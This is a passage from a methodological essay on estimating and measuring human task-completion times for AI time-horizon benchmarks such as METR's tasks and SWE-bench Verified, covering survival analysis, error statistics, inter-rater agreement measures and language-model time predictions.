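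Survival analysis suits attempts in which people were still making progress when they hit a time limit or had to leave for an unrelated reason. Interruptions, which Kwa and colleagues give as a possible reason for excluding failures, are close to ideal for this method because someone called away after three hours still needed more than three hours. For tasks with many such attempts, the censored fit is also a better match for an estimator who was asked when five out of ten people will have finished, because that question includes the slow people whose times METR's rule leaves out.

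The method assumes that everyone would have finished eventually, which can easily be false. METR checked that its tasks were possible by having at least one person complete each of them, often a staff member working outside the baseline conditions. But a task that one person can do may be one that another could never do. If the third person in the example would never have solved it, there is no finishing time to estimate, and the 9.1 hours implied by the fit has no meaning. It would then be more accurate to report separately that two out of three people succeeded and that those who did took about 2.4 hours.

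Survival analysis also assumes that stopping reveals nothing about how much work was left, beyond the fact that the task was unfinished. People who choose when to quit probably break this assumption, because they are more likely to leave when they are stuck. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of interactive, game-like puzzles, reports 2,893 attempts by 486 members of the public. The median successful attempt lasted 8.1 minutes, and the median failed attempt lasted 5.9. Some of that difference may come from which puzzles people failed, but if most failures came from persistent people running out of time, we would expect failed attempts to be the longer ones. When people quit because they can see that a lot of work remains, even the censored fit will underestimate how long the task takes.

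Dividing the total time across all attempts by the number of successes doesn't assume that the people who failed could have finished. It estimates how many paid hours an employer would need to get one finished job from this pool of people, if each new person starts from scratch. But the estimate depends heavily on when people give up, so a change in pay could alter it even if the task stayed the same.

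The 5.5-hour estimate can also look further from the censored fit than it is, because part of the gap is the difference between a mean and a median. If people were equally likely to finish in any given hour, however long they had already worked, 5.5 hours would be the standard survival estimate of the *mean* time. The corresponding median would be 5.5 × ln 2, or 3.8 hours, the same as the log-normal fit.

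For METR's tasks, it would be safest to publish both the success-only time and the censored fit, with the number of attempts behind them. METR confirmed in a January note that survival analysis would lengthen its task times, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that accounting for the failures raises AI time horizons by 28% to 47%. Choosing well between the two figures for a particular task would require a record of whether the person in each failed attempt ran out of time, gave a wrong answer, left for a better-paid task, or got stuck.

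When nobody succeeds, none of these methods produces a reference time. Survival analysis gives only a lower limit, because every increase in the median makes the failures more likely. METR uses an estimate for such tasks, and the failures can help check it. Suppose three qualified people each work seriously for eight hours without finishing a task that an expert says takes four. If the expert is right and log completion times have a standard deviation of ln 2, each person had about a 16% chance of needing more than eight hours, and the chance of all three needing that long is about 1 in 250. So either the estimate is much too low or the task requires something these people didn't have.

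## Comparing estimates with measured times

An evaluator who has measured times for some tasks can calculate how far off the estimates for those tasks were, and use that error to judge estimates for tasks that nobody has timed. This works only if the timed tasks resemble the untimed ones.

### Running the comparison

The evaluator sorts the estimated tasks into bands by estimated length, such as under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and 1 to 4 hours, then draws tasks at random from each band. Without the bands, a sample from a suite like METR's would contain very few long tasks. The evaluator should fix the list before anyone starts work and keep every task on it in the results, including those nobody finishes. Qualified people then do the tasks under the conditions the estimators had in mind.

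People whose work is being timed should not see the estimates. Jones and Cullum (2019), in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, describe a software company, SiP, where developers estimated their own tasks and entered the hours worked at the end of each day. Missed estimates came up at weekly meetings. Of 8,252 SiP tasks, 37% took exactly as long as estimated, according to Shape of Code's *over under estimation factor for most estimates* (2022). Nobody predicts software work that accurately, so the matches must have other causes. Some come from rounding, since Cullum, who ran the company, says that people rounded the recorded hours the same way as the estimates. Others probably come from people adjusting their work or their records to fit their estimates.

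With a limited budget, timing many tasks once is usually better than timing a few tasks repeatedly. Suppose estimators' errors have a standard deviation of ln 2 on the log scale, and each baseline adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.78 on the same scale, METR's figure. With 95% confidence, 60 baselines on 60 different tasks would give the average error to within a factor of 1.3 either way, compared with a factor of 1.5 for four baselines on each of 15 tasks. A few tasks still need repeat baselines to distinguish the estimators' errors from ordinary differences between the people timed.

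### Five statistics on six tasks

The basic quantity is the log ratio, ln(estimated time / reference time). It is zero for a perfect estimate, −0.69 for an estimate of half the reference time, and +0.69 for double.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks with time labels that *BRIDGE* (2026) rightly describes as coarse: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to 1 hour, 1 to 4 hours, and over 4 hours. In METR's small check of these labels, Kwa and colleagues converted each label to a single time and collected seven baselines on six tasks.

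| Label | Assigned time (minutes) | Measured time (minutes) | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 | 8 | −0.72 |
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 | 26 | −1.90 |
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 | 67 | −2.84 |
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 | 84 | −3.07 |
| 1 to 4 hours (two tasks) | 120 | 131.6 on average | −0.09 |

The five usual statistics give very different impressions of these estimates. The calculations below use 131.6 minutes for both of the longer tasks.

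| Statistic | Perfect score | Score on the six tasks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log ratio (bias) | 0 | −1.45, so estimates average 23% of the measured time | Errors in opposite directions, which cancel |
| Spread (standard deviation of the log ratios) | 0 | 1.34, or a factor of 3.8 | Any error that is the same for every task |
| Share within a factor of two | 100% | 33% | The direction of the errors, and how bad the worst ones are |
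| Rank correlation (agreement between the two orderings) | 1 | 0.84 | Everything except the order |
| Calibration slope (log estimate on log reference time) | 1 | 1.05 | Constant errors and scatter |

The estimates were too low by a factor of 8.4 on the short tasks, whose measured times have a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes, but by only about 10% on the long ones. The overall bias of 23% therefore doesn't describe either group well, and an evaluator should calculate the bias for each group as well as overall.

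The spread and the share within a factor of two both include noise from the reference times. If every task had a single baseline, a perfect estimator would still show a spread of 0.78 and get only 63% of tasks within a factor of two. With four baselines per task, the share would be 92%. To estimate how much of the spread comes from the estimators, the evaluator can subtract variances:

estimators' variance = observed variance − 0.78² / (baselines per task)

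Rank correlation depends heavily on the range of task lengths in the sample. If estimates typically miss by a factor of three, the correlation between log estimates and log true times would be about 0.85 on tasks spread evenly, on a log scale, from one minute to eight hours. On tasks between one and four hours, it would be 0.34, although the estimators are no worse. A high correlation across a whole suite is easy to get, because almost anyone can tell a two-minute task from an eight-hour one.

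The slope of 1.05 is the most misleading score in the table. A slope of 1 should mean that the error factor doesn't change with task length, but the error factor is 8.4 for one label and 1.1 for the other. Between the two groups' averages, the measured times differ by a factor of 4 and the assigned times by a factor of 31, which gives a slope of about 2.5. Four tasks with quite different measured times all have the same estimate, which flattens the fitted line and happens to bring its slope close to 1.

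Noise in the reference times also lowers the slope. With one baseline per task, even perfect estimates would have a slope of about 0.84 on tasks from one minute to eight hours, and only 0.21 on tasks from one to four hours. Plotting the individual tasks is therefore useful before interpreting a slope.

### Why the shortest labels were so far off

Part of the eightfold error comes from how METR converted labels into minutes. METR assigned 3.9 minutes to the "under 15 minutes" tasks, which is the geometric mean of 1 and 15 and treats one minute as the shortest plausible fix. A lower limit of 5 minutes would have given 8.7. But no choice of midpoint could remove the whole error, because three of the four tasks took longer than 15 minutes, and even 15 minutes, the most the label allows, is too low by a factor of 2.2.

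The labels are also meant for an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the codebase, which METR's baseliners lacked. If the labels are right for such an engineer, unfamiliarity must have added at least 11, 52 and 69 minutes to the three tasks that took longer than their labels. That is plausible, since contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers on METR's own code, although maintainers know far more than anyone could learn in a few hours. The added time must vary by task, because one baseliner needed only 8 minutes in total.

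An extra hour of this kind would be hard to detect in the two longer tasks. They took between two and three hours, so they would still fall within the "1 to 4 hours" label without the extra hour. The good match on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that annotators estimate long tasks better than short ones.

The rest of the difference is estimator error and some chance, since almost every task had just one baseline. The annotators had seen the correct fix before estimating, so they may well have been too optimistic. But their error could be anywhere from zero to more than a factor of two, because six tasks and one group of baseliners are too little data to separate it from the extra time the baseliners needed because of unfamiliarity.

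In a better experiment, annotators would estimate times in minutes, which removes the midpoint problem. Researchers would then time two groups on the same tasks, one new to the codebase and one that had already spent a few hours with it. The difference between the groups' times would show how much time unfamiliarity adds, and the difference between the second group's times and the estimates would show the annotators' error. The experiment should also include the "15 minutes to 1 hour" tasks, since METR timed none of them. The "over 4 hours" tasks matter less because there are only three.

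### The effect on weak and strong systems

If every estimate were too low by the same factor, every AI system's time horizon would be too low by that factor, and comparisons between systems would survive. SWE-bench's labels are less accurate for short tasks, so they affect weak systems more. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons for six systems on both sets of tasks:

| AI system | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) | Ratio |
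|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | 18.2 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29.0 | 16.9 | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 0.8 |

A weak system solves mainly the easiest tasks. If those tasks take a contractor half an hour but are estimated at four minutes, the system's measured time horizon will be far too short. A stronger system's horizon depends more on the longer tasks, where METR found little error in the estimates. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, horizons rose about sixfold on METR's tasks and about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days on SWE-bench, compared with 143 days for 2024 systems on their own tasks, and suggest that the time estimates may explain the difference.

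The labels probably don't explain the whole difference. The ratio doesn't fall steadily as systems improve, and the SWE-bench results came from a public repository of submissions, so the systems may have run with different supporting software. The two lowest SWE-bench horizons are also shorter than the time assigned to any task in the benchmark. They were extrapolated from systems that failed most of even the easiest tasks, so their exact values are unreliable.

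Changing 3.9 minutes to 32.9 wouldn't by itself fix the data, because the "under 15 minutes" tasks would then have a longer assigned time than the "15 minutes to 1 hour" tasks, which METR set at 30 minutes. The second group presumably needs a correction too, but no baselines exist to show how large it should be.

### How well developers predict software work

Software companies have compared estimates with recorded times for decades, on far more than six tasks. According to Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024), about 30% of estimates for short internal tasks are accurate, 68% are within a factor of two, and 95% are within a factor of four. The last two figures match a normal distribution of log ratios with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ln 2.

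These results probably overstate how accurate estimates of AI tasks are. For about 86% of the tasks at SiP, one developer both made the estimate and did the work, usually in code that the company already knew. Reading an unfamiliar task and guessing how long a stranger would need is harder. The recording problems at SiP also make the estimates look more accurate than they were.

The SiP data, with about 10,000 estimates by 22 developers, shows how the error changes with length. Jones and Cullum fitted this equation, in hours:

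actual time = 1.1 × (estimated time)^0.87

By this equation, developers underestimated tasks that they expected to take less than about two hours and overestimated longer ones. Tasks estimated at one hour took 1.1 hours (geometric mean), while those estimated at 100 hours took 38. Jones and Cullum suggest that short interruptions have a bigger effect on short tasks. They also note that developers on internal projects may give large estimates to be safe, because finishing under budget looks good.

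However, this equation predicts actual time from estimates, whereas the calibration slope predicts estimates from actual time. The two slopes multiply to give the share of variance explained, which was just over 70% here. The calibration slope is therefore about 0.7/0.87, or 0.8, rather than the 1/0.87 it would be if estimates and actual times were perfectly related. A task that took ten times as long as another had, on average, an estimate only six or seven times as long. So the same developers can seem to exaggerate or understate differences in length, depending on whether we group tasks by their estimates or by their actual times.

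For tasks that nobody has timed, the evaluator has only the estimate, so an equation like Jones and Cullum's is the right kind for correcting it. But their numbers shouldn't be applied to AI tasks. When they allowed for differences between projects, the correction ranged from 0.6 for one project to 1.5 for another. In *The CESAW dataset*, which covers 61,817 tasks, Jones and Nichols (2021) also found that accuracy depended on the project, the estimator and the use of round numbers. A correction measured on web-development tasks could easily make cybersecurity estimates worse.

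Practice doesn't seem to make estimates much more accurate. Jones and Cullum found that their predictions did not noticeably improve when they allowed for developers' growing experience. Shape of Code reports that individuals tend to consistently overestimate or underestimate. If that holds for AI tasks, an evaluator can improve the estimates by having each person estimate some tasks with known reference times, then correcting for that person's average error.

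Whole projects show a different pattern from small tasks. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen found that 60% to 80% of projects ran over their budget or schedule, with average overruns of 30% to 40%. (They think the 89% average overrun in a well-known report from the Standish Group, a consultancy, is much too high.) But companies bidding for work have a good reason to estimate low that people estimating AI tasks don't have. So it is hard to say whether estimates for week-long AI tasks will be too high, like SiP's larger estimates, or too low, like those for most projects.

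Replacing experts with a formula might not make estimates more accurate. *Estimation of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reviewed 16 studies and found that expert judgement was more accurate on average than formal models in ten of them. Asking experts for their own uncertainty ranges doesn't work well either, because people's 90% ranges are systematically too narrow, according to an article on InfoQ. It recommends basing ranges on past errors instead. If those errors had a spread of ln 2 on a log scale and no bias, an 8-hour estimate would have an 80% range of about 3.3 to 19 hours.

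### Developers' forecasts in METR's trial

METR collected forecasts in a randomised trial of AI coding tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in codebases they had worked on for five years on average. Before learning whether they could use AI on a task, developers forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without it.

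The developers' forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.59 for tasks done without AI and 0.64 for tasks done with it. Both correlations are moderate, but METR had asked for tasks of no more than two hours, and a narrow range lowers correlations. The same developers' forecasts would probably have correlated much more strongly with actual times on a suite of tasks ranging from one minute to 30 hours.

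The developers expected AI to cut completion times by 24%, but it increased them by 19%. Tasks took two hours on average, and the raw average was 34% longer with AI than without, which implies about 100 minutes without AI and 135 with it. For those two groups of tasks, the developers had forecast averages of 106 minutes without AI and 87 with it. On average, their forecasts were close for their usual way of working but far too optimistic for work with a tool that many of them had only recently started using.

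The correlations alone would not have shown this, since the forecasts with AI had the higher correlation despite being much more biased. METR's estimators also have to imagine unusual conditions, such as an expert working without context or AI tools. A good record of estimating their own work isn't enough to show that they can estimate times under those conditions.

The trial also shows the risk of relying on memory. After finishing all their tasks, the developers still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. Yet the times they had reported for individual tasks were sound. On tasks with screen recordings, the reported times showed a 24% slowdown and the recordings showed 25%. When an evaluator uses hours from informal test runs, it therefore matters whether the tester noted them task by task or recalled them later.

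### The tasks that nobody times

In the January 2026 version of its suite, METR used estimates for 84% of the tasks of eight hours or more and about 20% of the shorter ones, based on the total that Nguyen and Fithian give. Some tasks have estimates because too few people succeeded at them, so the estimated tasks are probably harder to finish than their length suggests.

Good estimates can look biased if evaluators get measured times only for the shorter tasks. Suppose experts estimate that each of a hundred tasks takes eight hours, and the true times are log-normal with a geometric mean of eight hours and a standard deviation of ln 2 in log time. If evaluators get times only for the tasks that take less than eight hours, those times will have a geometric mean of 4.6 hours, and the experts will seem to have overestimated by a factor of 1.7. The other tasks have a geometric mean of 13.9 hours,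 so the experts underestimated them by the same factor. An evaluator who tried to correct the remaining estimates by cutting them to 4.6 hours would make them too low by a factor of three.

METR's trial lost tasks in this way even though developers had chosen the work themselves. The developers dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard, and failed to finish another 13. Becker and colleagues found no sign that losing these tasks had affected their estimate of the slowdown, which compares two randomly assigned groups. But forecasts were presumably furthest below the time needed on the tasks that proved too hard, so the forecasts were probably less accurate overall than the completed tasks suggest.

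Timing people without AI tools may be getting harder too. In a February follow-up, METR (2026) reported that some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Reference times for unaided work could increasingly come from tasks people don't mind doing without AI.

Evaluators can limit the problem by reporting how many of the sampled tasks in each band produced a usable time, and by calculating the best and worst cases for the rest. Suppose they sample 20 long tasks, get times for 12, and find that nine of those estimates are within a factor of two. Reporting 75% would mean assuming that the estimates for the other eight tasks are just as accurate. The share for all 20 could be anywhere from 45%, if none of those eight estimates is within a factor of two, to 85%, if all of them are. Letting people work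 longer on the eight tasks would narrow that range, and would improve the comparison more than timing another dozen short tasks.

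## Measuring agreement among estimators

When nobody has timed a task, an evaluator can still ask several people how long it would take and measure how much their estimates differ. If two estimates differ by a factor of four, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of two or more, but close agreement doesn't guarantee that either is accurate.

### Collecting independent estimates

Estimators should work alone from the same written question, without seeing each other's answers, the solution or a language model's guess. The evaluator should save these first answers before anyone discusses them. Asking for minutes is better than asking for bands, since minutes can be sorted into bands later. Under SWE-bench's bands, estimates of 14 and 16 minutes count as disagreement, while estimates of 65 and 235 minutes count as agreement.

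Written reasons also help, because they show whether two estimators had the same task in mind. OpenAI asked its SWE-bench annotators to explain each time label and to rate their confidence in their answers from 1 to 5.

Ideally, every estimator judges every task, which makes it easy to spot someone who always guesses high. This is usually impractical for large projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers labelled 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each. A reasonable compromise is to have everyone estimate the same 20 or so tasks, including some with reference times, and divide up the rest.

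### Intraclass correlation for times in minutes

The usual measure of agreement among numerical estimates is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between tasks. It should be calculated on the logarithms of the times, because with raw minutes a few very long tasks would dominate the result.

Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each measurement as a sum of four parts. For time estimates, these are:

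log estimate = overall average + task difference + estimator's bias + noise

The bias is one person's tendency to guess high or low on everything. Noise covers all the other errors. If the variances of the last three parts are T, B and N, there are two versions of the coefficient:

absolute agreement = T / (T + B + N)

consistency = T / (T + N)

Suppose one person estimates three tasks at 15, 60 and 240 minutes, and another says 60, 240 and 960. Consistency is 1, because the second person's times are always four times the first's, but absolute agreement is only 0.67. Time horizons depend on the actual minutes, so absolute agreement is normally the one to report. Consistency is enough if the evaluator plans to correct each person's bias using tasks with known times. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when they differ, since a gap is a sign of bias.

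To calculate absolute agreement from a complete table of n tasks and k estimators, an evaluator needs three mean squares from a standard analysis of variance:

(M_task − M_noise) / (M_task + (k − 1)M_noise + (k/n)(M_estimator − M_noise))

In the example, with base-2 logarithms, M_task is 8, M_estimator is 6 and M_noise is 0. The result is 8/(8 + (2/3) × 6), or 0.67 again. Any other base would give the same answer.

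This formula doesn't apply directly when different people estimate different tasks, as in OpenAI's project. A simpler "one-way" version counts differences between estimators as noise. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* used it because not every listener had rated every recording. The one-way version shouldn't be used when every estimator has estimated every task and the estimators have noticeable biases, because Liljequist and colleagues show that it then measures neither agreement nor consistency correctly.

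### Why the range of tasks matters so much

Like rank correlation, the intraclass correlation depends heavily on the range of task lengths. The effect is easiest to see when differences between times are measured in doublings, where a factor of four is two doublings.

Suppose estimators are unbiased and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings (a factor of about 2.8). The noise variance is then 1.5², or 2.25. If task times are spread evenly on a log scale, the task variance is the square of their range in doublings, divided by 12.

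| Tasks | Range in doublings | Task variance | Noise variance | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold range, such as 6 seconds to 17 hours | 13.3 | 14.7 | 2.25 | 0.87 |
| 1 to 8 hours | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

The estimators are equally good in both rows. Just adding some very short tasks could raise a benchmark's agreement from "poor" to "good", in the conventional labels. Medical researchers have the same problem. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes that choosing participants of more varied ages can raise the coefficient for a brain scan.

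For this reason, the spread of the estimates, expressed in doublings or as a factor, is more useful than the coefficient alone. *How Replicates Can Inform Potential Users of a Measurement Procedure* explains that researchers compare errors with the variation between subjects when users don't know the measured quantity well enough to judge an error directly, as with a new psychological test. Readers can judge an error in time directly, such as a two-hour estimate that is wrong by a factor of three. An evaluator who reports a coefficient anyway should calculate it separately for the long tasks, since those depend on estimates.

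### Time bands and rankings

If people chose bands instead of minutes, the usual statistic is kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance. *LaoBench* (2025), a language benchmark, gives the basic formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which people agree, and p_e is the share expected if they chose labels at random in the same overall proportions. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) lists the final labels for OpenAI's 1,699 tasks: 24.5% under 15 minutes, 53.3% from 15 minutes to an hour, 19.4% from 1 to 4 hours, and 2.8% over 4 hours. Two people choosing at random in these proportions would agree 38% of the time. If they agreed on 70% of tasks, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 0.5.

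Basic kappa gives every disagreement the same weight, so "under 15 minutes" against "over 4 hours" counts no more than a disagreement between neighbouring bands. Weighted kappa, which compares two estimators, gives larger disagreements more weight. With the commonly used squared weights, a disagreement of three bands counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one band.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible, because it handles any number of estimators and tasks that some of them skipped. Its formula is:

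α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The evaluator should choose the ordinal version for time bands, since the version for unordered categories ignores how far apart the bands are.

Kappa and alpha can both be low despite high agreement when nearly all tasks belong in one band. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two people labelled the kinds of information in SWE-bench Verified issues. They agreed 96.6% of the time on whether an issue contained a summary, yet kappa was close to zero. Two people who each said yes at random to 98.3% of issues would have agreed just as often. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, prefer alpha partly because they think it handles such imbalance better. But for unordered categories and a large sample, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa, the version for several raters, so it has the same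 problem. It is safer to also publish the raw agreement and the share of tasks in each band.

Rank correlation is the right choice if only the order of the tasks matters. If one person estimates that three tasks take 5, 10 and 20 minutes, and another estimates 5, 10 and 20 hours for the same tasks, their rank correlation is perfect.

### What averaging can and can't fix

The average of several estimates is more reliable than one person's estimate. If a single estimator's reliability is ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k estimators:

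kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For tasks of 1 to 8 hours, where ρ is 0.25, the average of three estimates would have a reliability of 0.5, and reaching 0.8 would take 12 estimators. The typical error falls from 1.5 doublings with one estimator to 0.87 with the average of three, or from a factor of 2.8 to 1.8.

The Spearman–Brown formula closely matches the real ratings in *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, where four reviewers scored medical guidelines. The coefficient was 0.73 for one reviewer and 0.91 for the average of all four, and the formula predicts 0.92 for the average. Readers need to know which of the two coefficients a benchmark reports, because the one for the average can make the same ratings look much better.

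However, averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. If every estimate is a quarter of the true time, the average is too. Liljequist and colleagues show that adding the same amount to everyone's bias leaves the coefficient unchanged, so it can't be used to detect a shared error. Three annotators could have agreed perfectly on METR's four short SWE-bench tasks and still been too low by a factor of eight.

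Errors that estimators share on particular tasks are worse, because they make agreement look better. In the earlier example of tasks lasting 1 to 8 hours, each person's error could stay at 1.5 doublings, but with half of the error variance common to everyone. This could happen if, for example, they all overlooked the same awkward dependency in one task and all overrated the difficulty of another.

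| | All errors independent | Half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| One person's typical error | 1.5 doublings | 1.5 doublings |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Apparent reliability of an average of three | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Actual reliability of an average of three | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Error left with unlimited estimators | None | 1.06 doublings |

"Actual reliability" here is the squared correlation between the average estimate and the true time, on a log scale. No estimator is more accurate in the right-hand column, but agreement is more than twice as high. Researchers could distinguish the two situations only by comparing the estimates with measured times.

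### How estimators come to agree too easily

Showing annotators the solution can lead them to make the same errors. For *SWE-bench Multimodal*, three annotators sorted 100 tasks into OpenAI's four time bands and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78. Given the mix of labels, this means pairs of annotators chose the same band about 86% of the time. That is high agreement for such a hard judgement, but the annotators could see the reference patch, the code change that had fixed the issue. They said afterwards that its size was one of their strongest clues.

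The labels tracked patch size closely. Of the 13 tasks labelled under 15 minutes, 12 had patches of ten lines or fewer. The other patch had 163 lines, mostly in an automatically generated file. All six tasks labelled over four hours had patches of at least 186 lines. Three people who had only counted lines would also have agreed very well. Patch size must be somewhat related to how long a fix takes, but it is a poor measure of the hours spent finding where a three-line fix belongs. The annotators noticed this and said they sometimes allowed extra time for small but difficult edits.

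The wording of the time bands may have pushed estimators in the same direction. OpenAI's instructions illustrate the longest band with a fix "changing >100 lines of code", and *SWE-bench Multimodal* used the same example. Such an example is an anchor, a figure that pulls people's answers towards it, so it makes labels more uniform even if 100 lines is a poor sign of four hours' work.

Discussion can have a similar effect. Oliva and colleagues had a team of seven label 840 coding tasks for the clarity of the issue and the quality of the tests. Agreement about the tests was unusually high in the first week, when many of the tasks came from a project the team had already discussed in depth, and fell when the team moved to other codebases. Oliva and colleagues attribute the early agreement to familiarity, which may well have made the labels more accurate. But people who have discussed a project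 together may also share mistaken assumptions, which would raise agreement too.

Some projects also add reviews until the raters agree closely enough. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), in which experts rated how far AI could automate various jobs, added reviews so that the ratings of each task had a standard deviation of no more than 1. Even so, alpha was only 0.54 for one question and 0.51 for the other. If evaluators did this with time estimates, the final spread would partly reflect their rule for when to stop adding reviews.

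None of these projects compared estimates made with and without the suspected influence. An evaluator could do so with little extra work by choosing tasks that have measured times and showing the solution to a random half of the estimators. If seeing the solution brings the estimates closer to each other but no closer to the measured times, the extra agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

### What benchmarks have published

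OpenAI published no agreement figure for SWE-bench Verified's time labels, although many later studies rely on them. *SWE-smith* (2025) explains that each task's three labels were combined by taking the majority choice, or the median if all three differed. A final label of "15 minutes to 1 hour" could therefore come from three people who agreed or from three who chose different bands.

Oliva and colleagues calculated alpha from OpenAI's raw annotations, but only for the other two questions, test quality (0.41) and issue clarity (given as 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another). They skipped the time labels because OpenAI hadn't used them to filter out flawed tasks. Agreement within their own team was also low, even though the team met weekly to discuss disagreements. Its weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for clarity and from about zero to 0.39 for tests.

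These results don't measure agreement on the time labels, but they are a reason to doubt it. OpenAI told annotators that if an issue was too vague to solve, they could assume someone had clarified what was needed. Annotators who disagreed about what the issue meant could then have estimated the time for different jobs. The raw annotations are public, so calculating alpha for the time labels would be easy and very useful.

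Other benchmarks provide even less information about agreement. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers more programming languages, had two annotators label each task independently and then review each other's work to produce one agreed label. Its description of the process does not include how often the independent labels matched. For *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, two annotators each gave a range of times, and the benchmark's creators took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. This method keeps more information than bands do, but its description includes no measure of agreement. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) took its times from the editing history of a single annotator per task, so agreement cannot be measured.

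The strongest recent figures for agreement come from measured times, not estimates. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) had at least three people do each task and reported an intraclass correlation of 0.83 and an alpha of 0.86 for their times. The upper limit of its longest task-length band was 600 times that of its shortest. If the tasks were spread evenly over a range that wide and the calculation used log times, 0.83 would correspond to a spread of about 1.2 doublings between people. METR's baseliners have a spread of about 1.1 doublings, so the high coefficient is consistent with ordinary variation. Quality control had also removed outlying times, which raises agreement. Estimates made without doing the tasks could easily vary more.

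### Using disagreement to find unclear tasks

Even when estimates agree well overall, they may differ widely on a few tasks. Those tasks are worth rechecking, but large gaps often arise by chance. With errors of 1.5 doublings, about a third of all pairs of estimates would differ by more than a factor of four, and one in ten by more than a factor of 11, even if every task were perfectly clear. Zhou and colleagues used a cut-off of 1.3 times the faster time when they compared two workers' measured times on a task. About 86% of the pairs of estimates described above would exceed that cut-off.

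An evaluator should therefore correct for each person's usual bias, rank the tasks by how much disagreement remains, and start with the tenth that have the most. The estimators' written reasons should then show why they disagreed. One person may have pictured a maintainer doing the task and the other a newcomer, in which case the question needs rewording. If they disagreed about what counts as finished, the task itself needs rewording. Sometimes both understood the task, but one expected a simple fix and the other a long investigation. The time needed is then uncertain, and the evaluator should report a wide range.

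With only two or three estimates per task, it is hard to tell whether disagreement comes from an unclear task or a careless estimator without reading the estimators' reasons. *STABLEVAL* (2026) analyzed about seven ratings for each of 960 chatbot answers. Raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of the answers, but the analysis classed 8.2% as highly ambiguous. Much of the disagreement came from the raters, whose reliability varied a lot. Of the three methods tested, majority vote, which ignores those differences, gave the least stable rankings.

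Deleting disputed tasks can remove hard tasks as well as flawed ones, because people disagree more about hard tasks. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) found that people judging whether software fixes were correct spent longer on the cases they disagreed about. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI dropped a task if even one of its three annotators reported a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the sample. It then kept as many of the remaining long tasks as possible, yet only 45 of the final 500 had labels of more than an hour. That means about 12% of the long tasks survived, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. Many of the lost tasks may have been unusable. But long tasks are scarce and expensive to create, so it makes sense to rewrite the disputed ones where possible, then collect new estimates from people who haven't seen the old version.

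## Comparing human estimates with predictions by language models and from AI results

Getting three independent estimates for every task takes a lot of expert time, but two other methods don't need a person to read the task. An evaluator can give a language model the task's description and ask how long a person would take, or can estimate the human time from which AI systems solved the task. The two methods use different information, so they tend to go wrong for different reasons.

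### Asking a language model

The most informative test compares predictions with recorded working times. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used 1,000 tasks from open-source projects that tracked their work in JIRA, a system for managing software tickets. Each task had a developer's estimate and a recorded time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted each task's time from only the ticket's title and description, then again with ten example tasks and their true times added to the prompt.

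| Estimator | Rank correlation with recorded time | Correlation of the logarithms | Variance explained (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 | 23% |

Claude's estimates ordered the tasks almost as well as the developers' did, so Anthropic's description of them as only slightly worse is fair in that respect. But on a log scale the developers' estimates explained about twice as much of the variation, and time horizons depend on the actual minutes. Some of the developers' lead may be artificial, since people can round or adjust their recorded hours to match their estimates, as they did at SiP. The developers also knew the codebase, while Claude saw only a few lines of text. A model with access to all of a task's files might do better, and so might a newer model, since Sonnet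 4.5 was more accurate than Sonnet 4.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports a log correlation of 0.83 alongside Anthropic's figures. The two tests aren't comparable because Anthropic checked Claude's estimates against recorded times, whereas METR checked GPT-5's against people's estimates, which may contain the same mistakes as GPT-5's. GPT-5 also had an easier task because it was judging finished work. It read a summary of a whole session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including the code changes.

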